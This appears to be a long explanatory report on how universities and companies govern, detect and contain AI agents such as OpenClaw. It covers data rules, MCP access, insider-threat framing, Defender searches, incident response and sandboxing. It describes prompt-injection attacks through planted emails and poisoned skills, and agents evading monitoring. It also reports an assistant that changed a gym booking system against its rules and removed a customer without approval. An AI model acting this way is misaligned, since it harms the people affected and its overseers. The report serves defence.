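Wharton's *Policies, Standards, and Guidelines*, an index updated on 7 October 2026, confirms that the agent document is a guideline. Guidelines are "recommended best practices", while policies set expectations and standards set minimum requirements. Penn cautions that its university-wide guidance on generative AI "should not be viewed as a final policy". At the law school, Wagner's *agentic ai security* gives faculty practical advice on agents, labeled as working guidelines, not university policy.

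Wharton has already switched some features off. Its 31 July guide to AI tools lists ChatGPT's agent mode as not enabled in the university's workspace. Codex Local, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, is off by default, and people who want it must promise in writing to follow the security requirements. Wharton's *Anthropic*, a help page about the school's Claude accounts, lists Claude Cowork as unavailable, although Florida State supplies it. These settings restrict even people who have never heard of the guidelines, but only on accounts that the university manages.

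### Who answers for what an agent does

Wharton wants to hold users accountable for any action an agent takes on their behalf. As legal support, its guidelines quote a sentence they attribute to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the American states. The sentence is actually from a federal law, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000).

The content of the provision matters more than the mistaken citation. Under the provision, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person concerned. Wharton wants to establish that an agent's actions are legally attributable to a person, but the provision takes this for granted. It also concerns contracts and records of transactions, so it doesn't show who is responsible when an agent emails a class list to a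 stranger. Wharton can still hold its staff responsible under its own rules, as Vermont does, rather than under this law.

The law is more relevant to Eau Claire's warning. If an agent signs up for a service and accepts the terms by itself, the agreement isn't void just because software accepted it. It could bind the employee, the university or nobody, depending on the circumstances, and the employee might not know it exists.

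Accountability is only fair if people know what their agents are doing, so the guidelines would require any service with agent features to disclose them, explain how much the agent can do and get the user's consent. Users should also be able to limit an agent's permissions, set a time limit and cancel its access easily.

Approving each action is difficult in practice. Missouri S&T asks for human review before any action an AI tool suggests, but Wagner observes that agents often act in sequences that nobody approves step by step. People who see a confirmation box every few seconds soon stop reading it. Some products try to solve this by letting the language model decide which actions need approval. Wharton calls that insufficient oversight unless somebody has explicitly accepted the risk. This seems right, because a model that has misunderstood a task or is following hidden instructions is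 poorly suited to make that decision.

### Three kinds of account, four grades of data

Penn grades its data as low, moderate or high risk. Wharton divides the middle grade in two, because some moderate data identifies people. Wharton's *Data Classification and Management Standard*, which does set minimum requirements, gives examples of each:

- Low covers public web pages, job postings and published research data.
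- Moderate includes internal emails and budgets, as well as unpublished research that identifies nobody.
- Moderate with personal data includes student records and admissions applications, which FERPA or other laws protect.
- High includes health information, Social Security numbers, passwords, personnel files and the records of schoolchildren.

The guidelines then distinguish three kinds of agent account. Anybody can open a commercial account, free or paid. A protected account is covered by a contract with Penn that, among other things, prevents the provider from training its models on the university's data. The third kind has the same protection, and the provider also keeps no copy of the data afterwards.

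| Agent account | Low | Moderate | Moderate with personal data or student records | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected by a Penn contract | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, with a possible exception | Prohibited |
| Protected, and keeps no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

Whether an agent may be used with internal data depends on the contract. For student records, Wharton also wants the provider to keep no data, because a university can correct or delete a record in its own system but may not be able to reach a copy in an agent's chat history. The possible exception in the middle row depends on whether Penn must be able to erase people's data on request, for example under European or Californian privacy law, sooner than the provider would delete it anyway. No type of account is approved for high-risk data.

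The table is easy to apply once a person knows the data's classification and the type of account. The account type is harder to determine because a personal ChatGPT subscription and the university's version look much alike on screen. The table also doesn't account for what the agent can do. The same rule applies to an agent that can only read student grades and one that can change them, so the university also needs to limit agents' permissions.

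### Reconciling a class's grades

Suppose a course administrator wants an agent to compare the grades of 60 students in Canvas with the list the department sent to the registrar and report any differences. Each list has names, student ID numbers and final grades. These are student records, so they belong in the third column.

If she uses a personal subscription, the table prohibits the task, even if the provider promises not to train on her data. Deleting the names wouldn't help, because Wharton counts student ID numbers as personal data even when nothing else identifies the student. If she deleted the numbers too, the agent would have no way to match the lists.

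A protected account still isn't enough if it keeps its chat history, unless Penn decides to accept the extra copies. The contract bars the provider from training on the grades, but the agent's history would still hold copies outside the system in which Penn manages its records. If the agent found that a student had a B in Canvas and a B+ on the registrar's list, and the instructor corrected it the next day, the old grade would remain in that history.

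She may go ahead if she uses a protected account that keeps no data. She would give the agent permission to read one Canvas course and one list, perhaps for an hour. The agent would report the mismatch, and she would check it and make the correction herself. If one of the lists also included Social Security numbers, the task would move into the table's last column, and she couldn't use the agent for it until she removed those numbers.

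OpenClaw would have difficulty meeting the third standard because its memory files might hold notes about the students even if the model's provider kept no data. Wharton's condition applies to accounts that "otherwise retain data" as well as those that save chats.

In practice, the administrator could not have used an agent for this task in the summer of 2026. Wharton's ChatGPT and Claude workspaces can handle student records after a risk review, but their general-purpose agents were turned off. The school allows coding agents only for code. Its August guidance bars student records from them and limits them to code that handles, at most, internal data without personal details, so the administrator would have to talk to the security office even to have one write a script for comparing grades.

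She could upload both lists to the ordinary chatbot after the review. That is a little odd, because the agent guidelines require deletion, while the tools guide doesn't require it for ChatGPT. The stricter rule may be justified because an agent can collect far more data than a person would upload, but a copy of the same 60 grades is equally hard to erase in either case. For a class that size, a spreadsheet lookup formula would work without any AI.

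### What the systems that hold the data must do

Wharton's guidelines call it unreasonable to expect a typical user, "even with training", to work out the appropriate controls across several systems. Vermont's checklist leaves much of that work to users. Wharton would rely more on the systems that hold the data, such as Canvas or the payroll system, and on the people who run them.

The documented route for agents would usually be the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to other software. A system's owner sets up an MCP server, which gives agents access to a limited set of data and actions. For example, an agent might be able to read the grades in a course but not change them. MCP is already widely used, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer tools for building with it.

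When an agent first tries to connect, the user logs in and agrees to what it may do. The agent then receives a token, a temporary key that works only for those permissions, and sends it with each request. It never needs the user's password or browser session. The method is based on OAuth, the older standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July version makes it harder to confuse one organisation's keys with another's. For instance, an agent's software may not take credentials issued by one login service and use them with another.

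Under Wharton's additional conditions, an MCP server should require a PennKey login, give the agent access to only part of what the user can reach, and cut the agent off when the user's own access ends. The server must never expose high-risk data, even if something fails. It should also require users to confirm that they are connecting from a Penn-managed account, a check that relies on their honesty.

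Wharton wants access to last only as long as the task, but the July version of MCP describes how agents can obtain refresh tokens, which renew their access without another login. Tabata presents these as useful for work that continues long after the user has left. A system owner who follows Wharton's advice would have to refuse such tokens or make them expire quickly, and some of the jobs people most want to hand over would then stop halfway.

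None of this prevents an agent from ignoring the official route and using the browser. The guidelines therefore recommend further barriers for systems with sensitive data. The simplest is to ask the user for the password again. Wharton already does this for Workday, which holds its personnel and payroll data, and would require it for every system with high-risk data. An agent that has taken over an open session can't get past the second login without the user's help. But once the user has logged in for some other reason, an agent in the same browser could presumably use the system too.

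A stronger measure is to accept only university-owned computers that have only approved software. The security software on those machines could also block known agents. The system would enforce this with mutual TLS, which checks for a certificate, a digital file that the university installs on each approved device, before checking the user's login. A personal laptop with a valid password but no certificate could not connect. The certificate identifies the machine, not whoever is operating it, so it helps only if the university keeps agents off its own computers.

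The last duty is to keep records. The agent service, the MCP server and the system that holds the data should each log who authorised the access, what it covered, how long it lasted and whether the request succeeded. All the logs should go to one place, where staff can compare them and look for access that didn't come through an approved agent. In the Canvas example, the same team would need to see the logs of ChatGPT, Canvas and the MCP server, which the guidelines call "hypothetical", and would need time to act on what it found.

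A system's owner can also refuse agents entirely. This saves little work, because keeping them out still requires approved devices and a ban on connecting to services with agent features.

All of these measures work best for staff. Wharton generally manages the computers of its faculty and employees, but students bring their own, so a rule that only approved devices may open Canvas would lock them out of a system they need for coursework. The guidelines acknowledge that the risk will probably have to be accepted for Canvas, and they rely instead on better logs, help from vendors and a warning that students who let an agent use their PennKey session will face consequences. Wharton has meanwhile set up Claude accounts for its undergraduates, MBA students and doctoral students. The accounts include Claude Code, which can run commands on a student's own laptop and which students can start using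 after a short training module.

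## Treating the agent as an insider threat, and detecting it

Wharton can punish a student for letting an agent use a PennKey session only if someone detects it, which is difficult because the agent works through an authorized account. Security staff have long used the term "insider threat" for harm that comes through legitimate access, and many now apply it to agents.

### A definition written for people

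The University of Toronto's *Interim insider threat guidelines* (2025) describe an insider threat as the risk that somebody the university trusts, such as a contractor or a present or past member of staff, will misuse their access to its resources. The harm can be deliberate or accidental, and the university lists negligence, malice and coercion as causes. This description covers both an administrator who sells student records and one who emails them to the wrong address.

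Toronto wrote the guidelines about people and last updated them in March 2025, eight months before the first version of OpenClaw. Under them, an employee who installs OpenClaw would be the insider and the agent only a tool. Many security chiefs now count agents as insiders too. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of those chiefs, 78% included AI agents and other machine accounts in their definition of insider risk. Trellix, which ran the survey, sells security software.

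The US agency CISA has been less consistent. In May 2026, it joined five other agencies in publishing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using the agent's legitimate access to take data or disable defences while it seems to work normally. But when CISA revised its own Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, the new material on AI covered the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that this leaves out agents with permissions of their own, which several security executives consider the more urgent problem.

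### Why security staff make the comparison

An employee installs OpenClaw willingly and gives it passwords, so unlike most malicious software, it doesn't have to find its own way onto the computer or to the data. It then signs in with valid credentials, starts ordinary programs and sends messages from a normal account.

DTEX's *OpenClaw and Unauthorized AI Agents* (early February 2026) explains why this defeats many existing tools. Software that guards against data leaks tracks files, EDR tracks programs, and login systems are built on the assumption that a person chose each action. These tools usually can't show whether an employee or an agent opened a particular document. DTEX sells software that monitors staff for insider risk, so it benefits if companies conclude that their current tools aren't enough. But Wharton, which has no such product to sell, also found that the systems holding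 its data can't reliably detect agents.

Jamf, which sells management software for Apple devices, similarly writes in *OpenClaw* that an agent that follows hidden instructions in a prompt injection is "instructed" rather than exploited in the traditional sense. The agent opens files it is allowed to open and sends data through channels it is allowed to use, so an investigator finds no break-in.

Banks have more practice with insider threats than most employers. American Banker's February article *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* compares OpenClaw to "a rogue internal user" and notes that insider threats are "deeply familiar" to the industry. Banks commonly run EDR to catch unapproved software that opens privileged files, and their security teams get an alert if an ordinary developer's program suddenly tries to open sensitive system files. These defences should catch much of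 what a careless OpenClaw installation does, but they are much weaker against an agent that forwards a confidential email because another email contained an instruction to do so.

American Banker also cites the security company Token Security, which found OpenClaw or a variant on employee devices at up to 22% of the customers it monitors. That is high for a program then three months old, but the figure counts customers, so a company of 10,000 people is included even if the program is on only one laptop.

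### How far the comparison holds

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for treating agents as insider threats. The memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that cause damage, intentionally or not. An agent can meet both conditions, but most of the definitions refer to "a person", so existing programmes may leave agents out. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

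The paper is about government systems with classified data and models that pursue goals nobody gave them. It acknowledges that misbehaviour in laboratory tests doesn't establish how a model will behave at work. The more ordinary kinds of harm are probably more relevant to an office agent.

The comparison works best for access, where several of Toronto's measures against human insiders apply unchanged to agents. The university recommends limiting each person's access to what the job requires, and requiring two people to authorise the most powerful operations. It also suggests embedding markers in data that reveal whether somebody has removed it, and these work equally well whether a person or an agent took the file.

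Like human insiders, agents can also cause harm by accident. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August in which a user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user had wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved any of these actions.

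It's harder to say how common such incidents are. In the Trellix survey, 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident in the past year. On average, they attributed 28% of their incidents to such systems, 43% to careless people and 29% to deliberate abuse. But 63% of the security chiefs surveyed said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI, so the 28% figure is probably a rough guess. The survey also didn't separate serious incidents from trivial ones.

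It is already hard to tell who was responsible for an insider's actions, and agents make it harder. Suppose a log shows that an employee's account downloaded 3,000 files at three in the morning. The employee may have downloaded them, asked the agent to do it, or not known that the agent was following instructions in a stranger's email. The log entry could be identical in all three cases. The six agencies give a similar example, in which an attacker misuses a purchasing agent and the audit log looks legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity.

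"Functionally indistinguishable" overstates the similarity, though, because much of the work against human insiders depends on motive. Personnel and security staff look for warning signs such as a grievance or an acrimonious departure, and CISA's revised guide adds advice on risky separations from employees. An agent has no grievances and doesn't leave a job, and a background check on it would find nothing. Its behaviour can also change within seconds of reading a web page.

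Deterrence and discipline also fail on agents. The Meta executive's threat of dismissal could influence his team, but it had no effect on OpenClaw. An employer can delete an agent that leaks a file, but a copy reinstalled with the same model and settings will have the same weakness.

Agents differ most from human insiders in how outsiders can control them. The nearest human equivalent is coercion, which Toronto includes among its causes. A blackmailer has to find a secret and pressure each employee individually, and any of them may go to the police. With prompt injection, the same hidden text can work on every agent that reads it, and their owners may never find out. The six agencies concede that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents.

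Comparing an agent to an insider threat is useful for deciding what the agent may access and what to record about it, but it's a poor guide to dealing with the person who installed it. Wharton writes that an unapproved agent "makes a bad actor of a legitimate user, often inadvertently", which is fairer than treating the employee as a suspect. A stolen password may be a better comparison, because the security team cancels it at once without first deciding whether its owner is disloyal.

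### What Microsoft searches for

Microsoft has published searches that security staff can run in Defender, its security software. Each covers the past 30 days. The table describes the main ones in plain language.

| What the search reads | What a hit suggests | What staff check next |
|---|---|---|
| Program names and typed commands that contain "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" | An agent has run on this device, under this account | Whether the device belongs to an approved trial, who can reach the agent's controls, and what was installed recently |
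| Commands that install a skill from ClawHub | Somebody, or the agent itself, has added a skill | Whether the skill is on the approved list or only has a similar name, what its folder contains, and what ran afterwards |
| Apps with high-level permissions on the organisation's accounts | An outside program, possibly an agent, can read or change a lot of data | Whether anyone needs the app for work, who published it, and whether its permissions have suddenly grown |
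| Agent programs that have opened a listening port, a point where a program accepts connections | Other programs, and perhaps other computers, can contact the agent | Whether the agent needs the port and how far away it is reachable |
| Agent programs that have started a shell (a program for running typed commands) or a download tool | The agent is running commands or fetching files | Whether the new process touched stored passwords, installed software or contacted an unusual address |

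A hit doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. The device may be part of an approved test, or the records may contain "openclaw" only because someone opened a document with that name, such as the university's notice about the ban.

The search for skills lists those on the fewest devices first. In a company with an approved trial, an approved skill would appear on many machines, so a skill on only one is more likely to be a private experiment or an imitation of a trusted product.

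Hits for ports and shells need more interpretation, because a healthy OpenClaw installation would produce both. The port search also lists the address the program is listening on, so an analyst can tell whether the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine or is open to the network. If outsiders can reach it when they shouldn't, Microsoft advises isolating the machine and replacing every credential the agent used.

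The results are more informative together. In a hypothetical case, a laptop installs a skill at 10:00 that no other device has. At 10:02 the agent starts a download tool, and at 10:10 an unknown app gets permission to read the user's mail. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but the sequence closely resembles Microsoft's account of a poisoned skill and would justify isolating the laptop before investigating.

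The permissions search is the only one of the five that reads records about accounts instead of devices, so it can find an agent on a personal laptop if the user connected the agent to a work account through a registered app. The search requires an extra Microsoft product, App Governance. It also lists every other powerful app in the organisation, so somebody has to go through the results.

Microsoft has since made some of this work easier. In June, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced a preview of an inventory in Defender that recognises more than 20 kinds of local agent, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. The inventory can show whether each agent acts without asking for approval, and a map links the agent to the accounts and data it can reach. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits those of an Amazon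 cloud account, through which it can reach stored data and an encryption key. These details make the inventory more useful than a list of program names, because a security team with 80 agents to examine needs to know which could do the most damage.

The inventory covers only devices enrolled in Defender. Microsoft's instructions also require a particular licence and Microsoft's antivirus as the active one, which excludes organisations that rely mainly on another company's product. The inventory doesn't raise alerts, but security teams can write their own rules to do so. According to Microsoft's overview, it counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so one person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders appears as one entry. A separate tool announced in May lets some customers block what Microsoft (2026) calls "common ways that OpenClaw runs", which may not cover every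 way it can run.

Jamf gives similar advice for Macs. Staff can look for OpenClaw's installation folder, the file that starts it in the background, and keys for AI services in its settings. Jamf also suggests watching for traffic to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though this is a weak signal in workplaces that allow chatbots.

### Behaviour and logs

DTEX looks for behaviour instead of agents' names. Its investigators' warning signs include clicks faster than a person could make, text copied between personal and work apps, changes to automation rules that remain after a session ends, and messages that set off actions requiring special privileges. These signs could expose an agent that isn't on any list, but a fast typist using keyboard shortcuts might also trigger some of them. DTEX doesn't publish how often its methods are right.

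Wharton is more pessimistic, writing that there is "not a bullet proof detection method". It compares an agent on a user's own device to a malicious insider "where only some of their activities are suspect". Some agents will reveal themselves by doing things no human could, but many behave much like people. Wharton also expects some agents to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, although a well-behaved agent shouldn't.

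The paper still argues that detection is worthwhile if staff combine several sources, and its best idea is to compare logs. Suppose an agent in the school's managed ChatGPT workspace asks for a list of assignments through an MCP server for Canvas. If ChatGPT, the MCP server and Canvas all logged the request, an approved agent made it. If only the MCP server and Canvas logged it, the request came from an agent the school doesn't manage, perhaps one on a personal subscription.

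Wharton also treats a request that appears only in the Canvas log as access by an unapproved agent. This works only if staff already have some reason to think an agent made the request, because a student who opens the list of assignments in a browser also leaves an entry only in Canvas, and an agent using that browser leaves the same entry. Comparing the logs should be good at catching unapproved agents that use the official connection, but it can't distinguish other unapproved agents from their owners.

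The logs may also help detect prompt injection. If a teacher asked an agent for next week's deadlines and Canvas recorded a download of every student's grades, the agent did something the teacher didn't ask for. A request in the agent's log that has no matching record in Canvas is also worth investigating, because the data may have gone somewhere else.

OpenClaw keeps few records of its own, but Cloud Wars reports that Microsoft has extended its audit records to cover OpenClaw, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's command-line agent. However, the six agencies warn that agents produce enormous, repetitive logs, which makes it hard to extract meaningful information.

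### What the searches leave out

A search by name finds only the names on its list, and the list soon goes out of date as renamed versions and variants appear. Microsoft's searches for ports and shells use the same three names as its search for programs, so they will also miss any installation that the program search misses because of its name.

Personal devices are a bigger gap, because a university can examine only the traces they leave in its own systems.

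Agents inside a browser may not appear as a separate program, and some agents don't run on the user's computer. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that employees build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's credentials, and controls on devices and logins miss them.

### An invented example with 5,000 laptops

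In a made-up example, a university manages 5,000 laptops, 100 of which run an agent. The security team searches for agent names and 90 laptops match, of which 80 actually run an agent. The other ten belong to people who had opened the university's notice about OpenClaw or done something equally harmless.

| | Runs an agent | Doesn't run an agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| No hit | 20 | 4,890 | 4,910 |
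| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

This search is good by the usual standards. It found 80% of the agents, and almost 89% of its 90 hits are real. At half an hour per hit, the team can check them all in 45 hours.

But the team doesn't know that last figure. It has a list of 80 agents and doesn't know about the other 20, so it may well report that 1.6% of laptops run an agent when 2% do. The missing 20 are also not a random sample, and probably include some of the less common programs, which the team knows least about.

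Checking a sample of the remaining laptops by hand wouldn't help much. Among the 4,910 without a hit, about one in 245 runs an agent. If the team examined 250 at random, it would expect to find one, with about a 35% chance of finding none and wrongly concluding that the search had caught every agent.

The team would learn more from a second method that doesn't depend on names. Say the team reviews powerful app permissions and traces 40 agents to managed laptops, 32 of them already known and eight new. The name search had therefore caught 80% of the agents in an independent sample. If it caught the same share of all agents, the 80 known agents imply a total of about 100. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same machines, as they might with an agent that has an unfamiliar name and no connection to a work account.

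None of this covers computers outside the 5,000. If 60 lecturers had connected agents on their home computers to their university mailboxes, even a perfect search of the managed laptops would miss them all, although a review of app permissions might find a few. A university that truthfully reports finding and removing 80 agents could still have as many left.

### What monitoring costs the staff

The name search covers the records of all 5,000 laptops, including 4,900 whose users have done nothing wrong. It reveals fairly little about those users if nobody uses the records for anything else. But the search requires collecting the records in the first place, and Boulder's faculty objected to these records because they reveal what people read.

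Detecting agents by their behaviour is more intrusive. To judge whether somebody clicks too fast to be human, the software has to measure how fast that person normally clicks. In the example above, the university would measure the habits of 5,000 people to find the last 20 agents. DTEX warns that AI agents can infer health concerns or a search for a new job from ordinary signals. The same warning applies equally to software that studies how employees behave.

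Agents also create a new kind of record. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that employers can now obtain transcripts of Claude Code sessions from Anthropic. A transcript may be the only way for a security team investigating a leak to learn what the employee asked the agent to do. It may also contain every other question the employee asked that week, including clumsy ones. It leaves out settings on the employee's own machine and any work done with another company's model.

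The law may forbid some of this monitoring. In the Trellix survey, 46% of security chiefs named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier. Toronto's insider threat programme involves legal counsel and a data protection officer as well as security staff. People in these roles should have a say before a university starts collecting new data about its employees, because it's much harder to object to a system already in use.

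Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, doubts that surveillance works. In SecureWorld's article, he calls insider threats "needles in boxes of needles" because everyone under observation is an authorised user doing a job, and says "fear-based monitoring" has failed to change behaviour. He would rather coach people at the moment they do something risky. Aalto sells such coaching, but it would suit this problem. Most people who install OpenClaw presumably want to save time and might stop if somebody explained the risk.

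Wharton suggests that logs should ideally record the details of each request and its result or, if that is too intrusive, only that a request and a result occurred and were connected. With the reduced logs, staff could still spot an agent that no approved service had sent, but they couldn't see that a request for deadlines had returned grades, so they would lose the best evidence of prompt injection. That loss seems acceptable for most systems, though perhaps not for one that holds medical records.

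A university can start with the least intrusive method, an inventory of installed agents that the staff it covers can inspect. This shows who runs OpenClaw without recording how anyone types. Closer monitoring is easier to justify on the few machines that handle the most sensitive data.

### After a find

Suppose one of the 80 laptops belongs to an admissions officer whose agent could read her mailbox. If the laptop is part of an approved trial and nothing looks strange, the team can leave it alone. If not, Microsoft recommends following a prepared plan to isolate the laptop, replace credentials, review app permissions and examine the agent's files.

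Isolation means cutting the laptop off from the network so the agent can't send anything more. The team shouldn't wipe the laptop yet, because it holds evidence of what the agent did.

Copied tokens would still work, so the team also revokes them, which signs the agent out of the mailbox and every other service it had signed in to. The team then replaces the passwords and keys that the agent could have read. The officer should choose her new password on a different machine, or the agent might read that too. If the agent had the key to a shared departmental account, her colleagues will need new credentials too.

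Next, the team looks for anything that would let an attacker return, including newly approved apps, scheduled jobs and planted instructions in the agent's memory.

Finally, the team rebuilds the laptop from a clean copy of the system. Microsoft prefers this to a repair because an attacker may have left only a small change to a setting. A backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's notes without the credentials, while a copy of the whole program folder also includes the tokens. Restoring even the smaller backup could bring back a planted instruction.

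The companies in the Trellix survey needed about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. An OpenClaw agent on its default schedule would run 30 times in those 15 hours. It therefore makes sense to revoke tokens as soon as a suspicious find is confirmed, even if that interrupts someone's legitimate work for an afternoon.

The admissions officer's mailbox probably contains applicants' personal data, so the university also has to determine whether a breach occurred and whom it must notify. Under Toronto's guidelines, the data protection officer handles this process with help from legal counsel. The admissions officer's account of what she asked the agent to do, and when, could save the investigators days.

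If the agent had been on her personal laptop, the university could have revoked the agent's tokens and changed her university password, but it couldn't have isolated or rebuilt a computer it doesn't own. It would have had to ask her to bring the laptop in.

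## Permitting agents under conditions: Microsoft's and Singapore's guidance

An institution can allow agents under conditions that limit the damage when one goes wrong, instead of banning them or repeatedly searching laptops for them. Microsoft and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) have both published such conditions for OpenClaw. Microsoft would clearly prefer that most organisations not use the program, while IMDA wants people to experiment with it carefully.

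### Microsoft's minimum

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft tells organisations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". It considers the program unsuitable for an ordinary workstation and says the right decision for most environments "may be not to deploy it".

Microsoft says teams that go ahead anyway should meet five conditions. It assumes an agent that browses the web and installs extensions will eventually read something malicious, so the conditions are mostly about containing an attack and recovering from it.

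| Condition | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated virtual machine, or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work | A hijacked agent can't read the employee's files, saved passwords or browser sessions | It can misuse everything on its own machine |
| Accounts, tokens and data that exist only for the agent, with nothing sensitive among them | A stolen token opens only the agent's accounts, and a leak does little harm | An attacker can act as the agent until somebody cancels the token |
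| Regular checks of the agent's saved instructions | Planted instructions have less time to work | A reviewer may miss an instruction that looks harmless |
| Backups of the agent's working state | The team can rebuild the machine without losing the agent's notes | A backup may contain a planted instruction |
| Regular rebuilding, and an immediate rebuild after anything suspicious | Hidden changes to settings and schedules don't survive | The same attack can succeed again on the new machine |

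The second condition probably provides the most protection. A separate computer offers little protection if the employee connects its agent to their real mailbox, because an attacker can then reach the mail through the agent without compromising the employee's regular laptop. Microsoft doesn't specify how often to rebuild. A weekly rebuild would remove a planted instruction within seven days, unless the backup restored it.

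### What Singapore adds

IMDA published its case study on 14 May. It drew on two government agencies, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, and on companies that had experimented with OpenClaw, including Microsoft, Tencent and the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab. IMDA repeats most of Microsoft's conditions and says much more about running an agent day to day.

The guidance first advises organisations to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw out of live business systems, systems that must not fail and anything that handles sensitive data. It also recommends running several agents with narrow roles, such as one for calendars and another for coding, instead of a single agent with access to everything. An attacker who hijacks the calendar agent through a meeting invitation can't then reach the source code, as long as the two agents don't share an account or a machine.

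IMDA would let agents do low-risk work alone but require a person to approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as making payments, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages outside the organisation on its behalf. Where possible, the system around the agent should enforce the approval, because an attacker may bypass an instruction in the agent's prompt or the model may "forget" it. For example, an agent whose account can only save drafts can't send email, even if it fails to follow an instruction to ask first.

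*NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that help run computer networks, supports this advice. Across 130 scenarios and three language models, safeguards that relied on the prompt or on a second check by a model reduced unsafe actions but let some through. A gate that checked each action against separate authorisation records blocked every unsafe action in the attacks tested, and the agents could still do useful work. This result assumes the attacker can't alter those records.

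IMDA recommends using an intermediary program to handle passwords and keys. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which the intermediary replaces with the real key before forwarding the request. A stranger who persuades the agent to reveal its credentials gets only the placeholder. A hijacked agent can still use the key by sending requests through the intermediary, so IMDA also recommends giving keys narrow permissions and having them expire quickly.

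All outgoing traffic should pass through a proxy, a program that decides which services the agent may contact. IMDA prefers this to a simple firewall list because a proxy can also inspect requests, limit their number and record them. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents on locked-down machines, describes a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from other programs the agent starts. The same setup gives the agent an ordinary user account and lets it write to only a few folders. One of these holds the agent's own settings, so somebody still needs to check it for planted instructions.

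IMDA says the emergency stop, the outgoing traffic rules and the logging must be outside the agent's control, because otherwise an attacker could have the agent turn them off.

### Testing the limits

A limit in a settings file may not work in practice. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* gives the example of Docker, a popular program for running software in containers. Docker's own traffic routing bypasses the computer's usual firewall rules, so an administrator can add a rule and see it in the list even though it doesn't restrict the agent's traffic.

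IMDA therefore tells organisations to ask the agent to do forbidden things and confirm that it fails. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) lists suitable tests, in which the agent tries to open a website that isn't on the allowed list, write in a forbidden folder, and change the computer's time server without asking anyone. Other tests check that the agent can still reach an allowed site and use an allowed folder, which matters because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass the tests of forbidden actions.

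The approval step needs testing too. In IMDA's example, someone asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", and the agent should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. The tester should also refuse permission and check what the agent does next, and try a long task with many steps.

Testing also helps because sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's sandbox is on by default. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), versions since 2026.3.31 automatically use the sandbox if the software it needs is present and the user hasn't configured anything. OpenClaw's documentation from May describes the sandbox as off by default. A team that relies on the sandbox should turn it on explicitly and then test whether it can be escaped.

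Once the agent is running, IMDA recommends installing updates promptly and training staff. It also recommends moving the logs, because OpenClaw by default writes them to a temporary folder that is emptied at every restart. IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially one that can run commands. This is sensible advice, but it conflicts with one of OpenClaw's main attractions, its ability to keep working while its owner is asleep.

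### A weekly report, before and after

An invented example shows the drawbacks of these conditions. Every Friday, a facilities coordinator at a university writes a report on building repairs that lists which jobs contractors have finished, which are late and why. She installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and schedules the report for three o'clock. The agent reads the week's email, opens the repairs system in her signed-in browser, checks her calendar for upcoming work, writes a page and emails it to her manager.

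This works well until a criminal takes over a contractor's email account and sends her a message with a hidden instruction telling the agent to forward every email that mentions an invoice, which its access allows it to do.

Under Microsoft's and IMDA's conditions, IT staff would set up a virtual machine and a separate account for the agent. Every Friday, the repairs system would export a list of job numbers, buildings, dates and statuses into a folder the agent can read. The proxy would let the agent contact only the language model's provider and one folder for drafts. The agent would save its report there, and the coordinator would check it and send it herself.

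The agent could no longer reach:

- her mailbox, calendar and contacts
- the files and saved passwords on her laptop
- any website she is signed in to, including the repairs system itself
- repair costs and the names of tenants and contractors, which the export leaves out
- any outside address except the model provider's

The counts and dates in the report would be as good as before. But the reason for a late job, perhaps a boiler part stuck in customs, would be in an email, so the coordinator would have to add it. The agent also couldn't ask a contractor for a missing date or answer the manager's questions.

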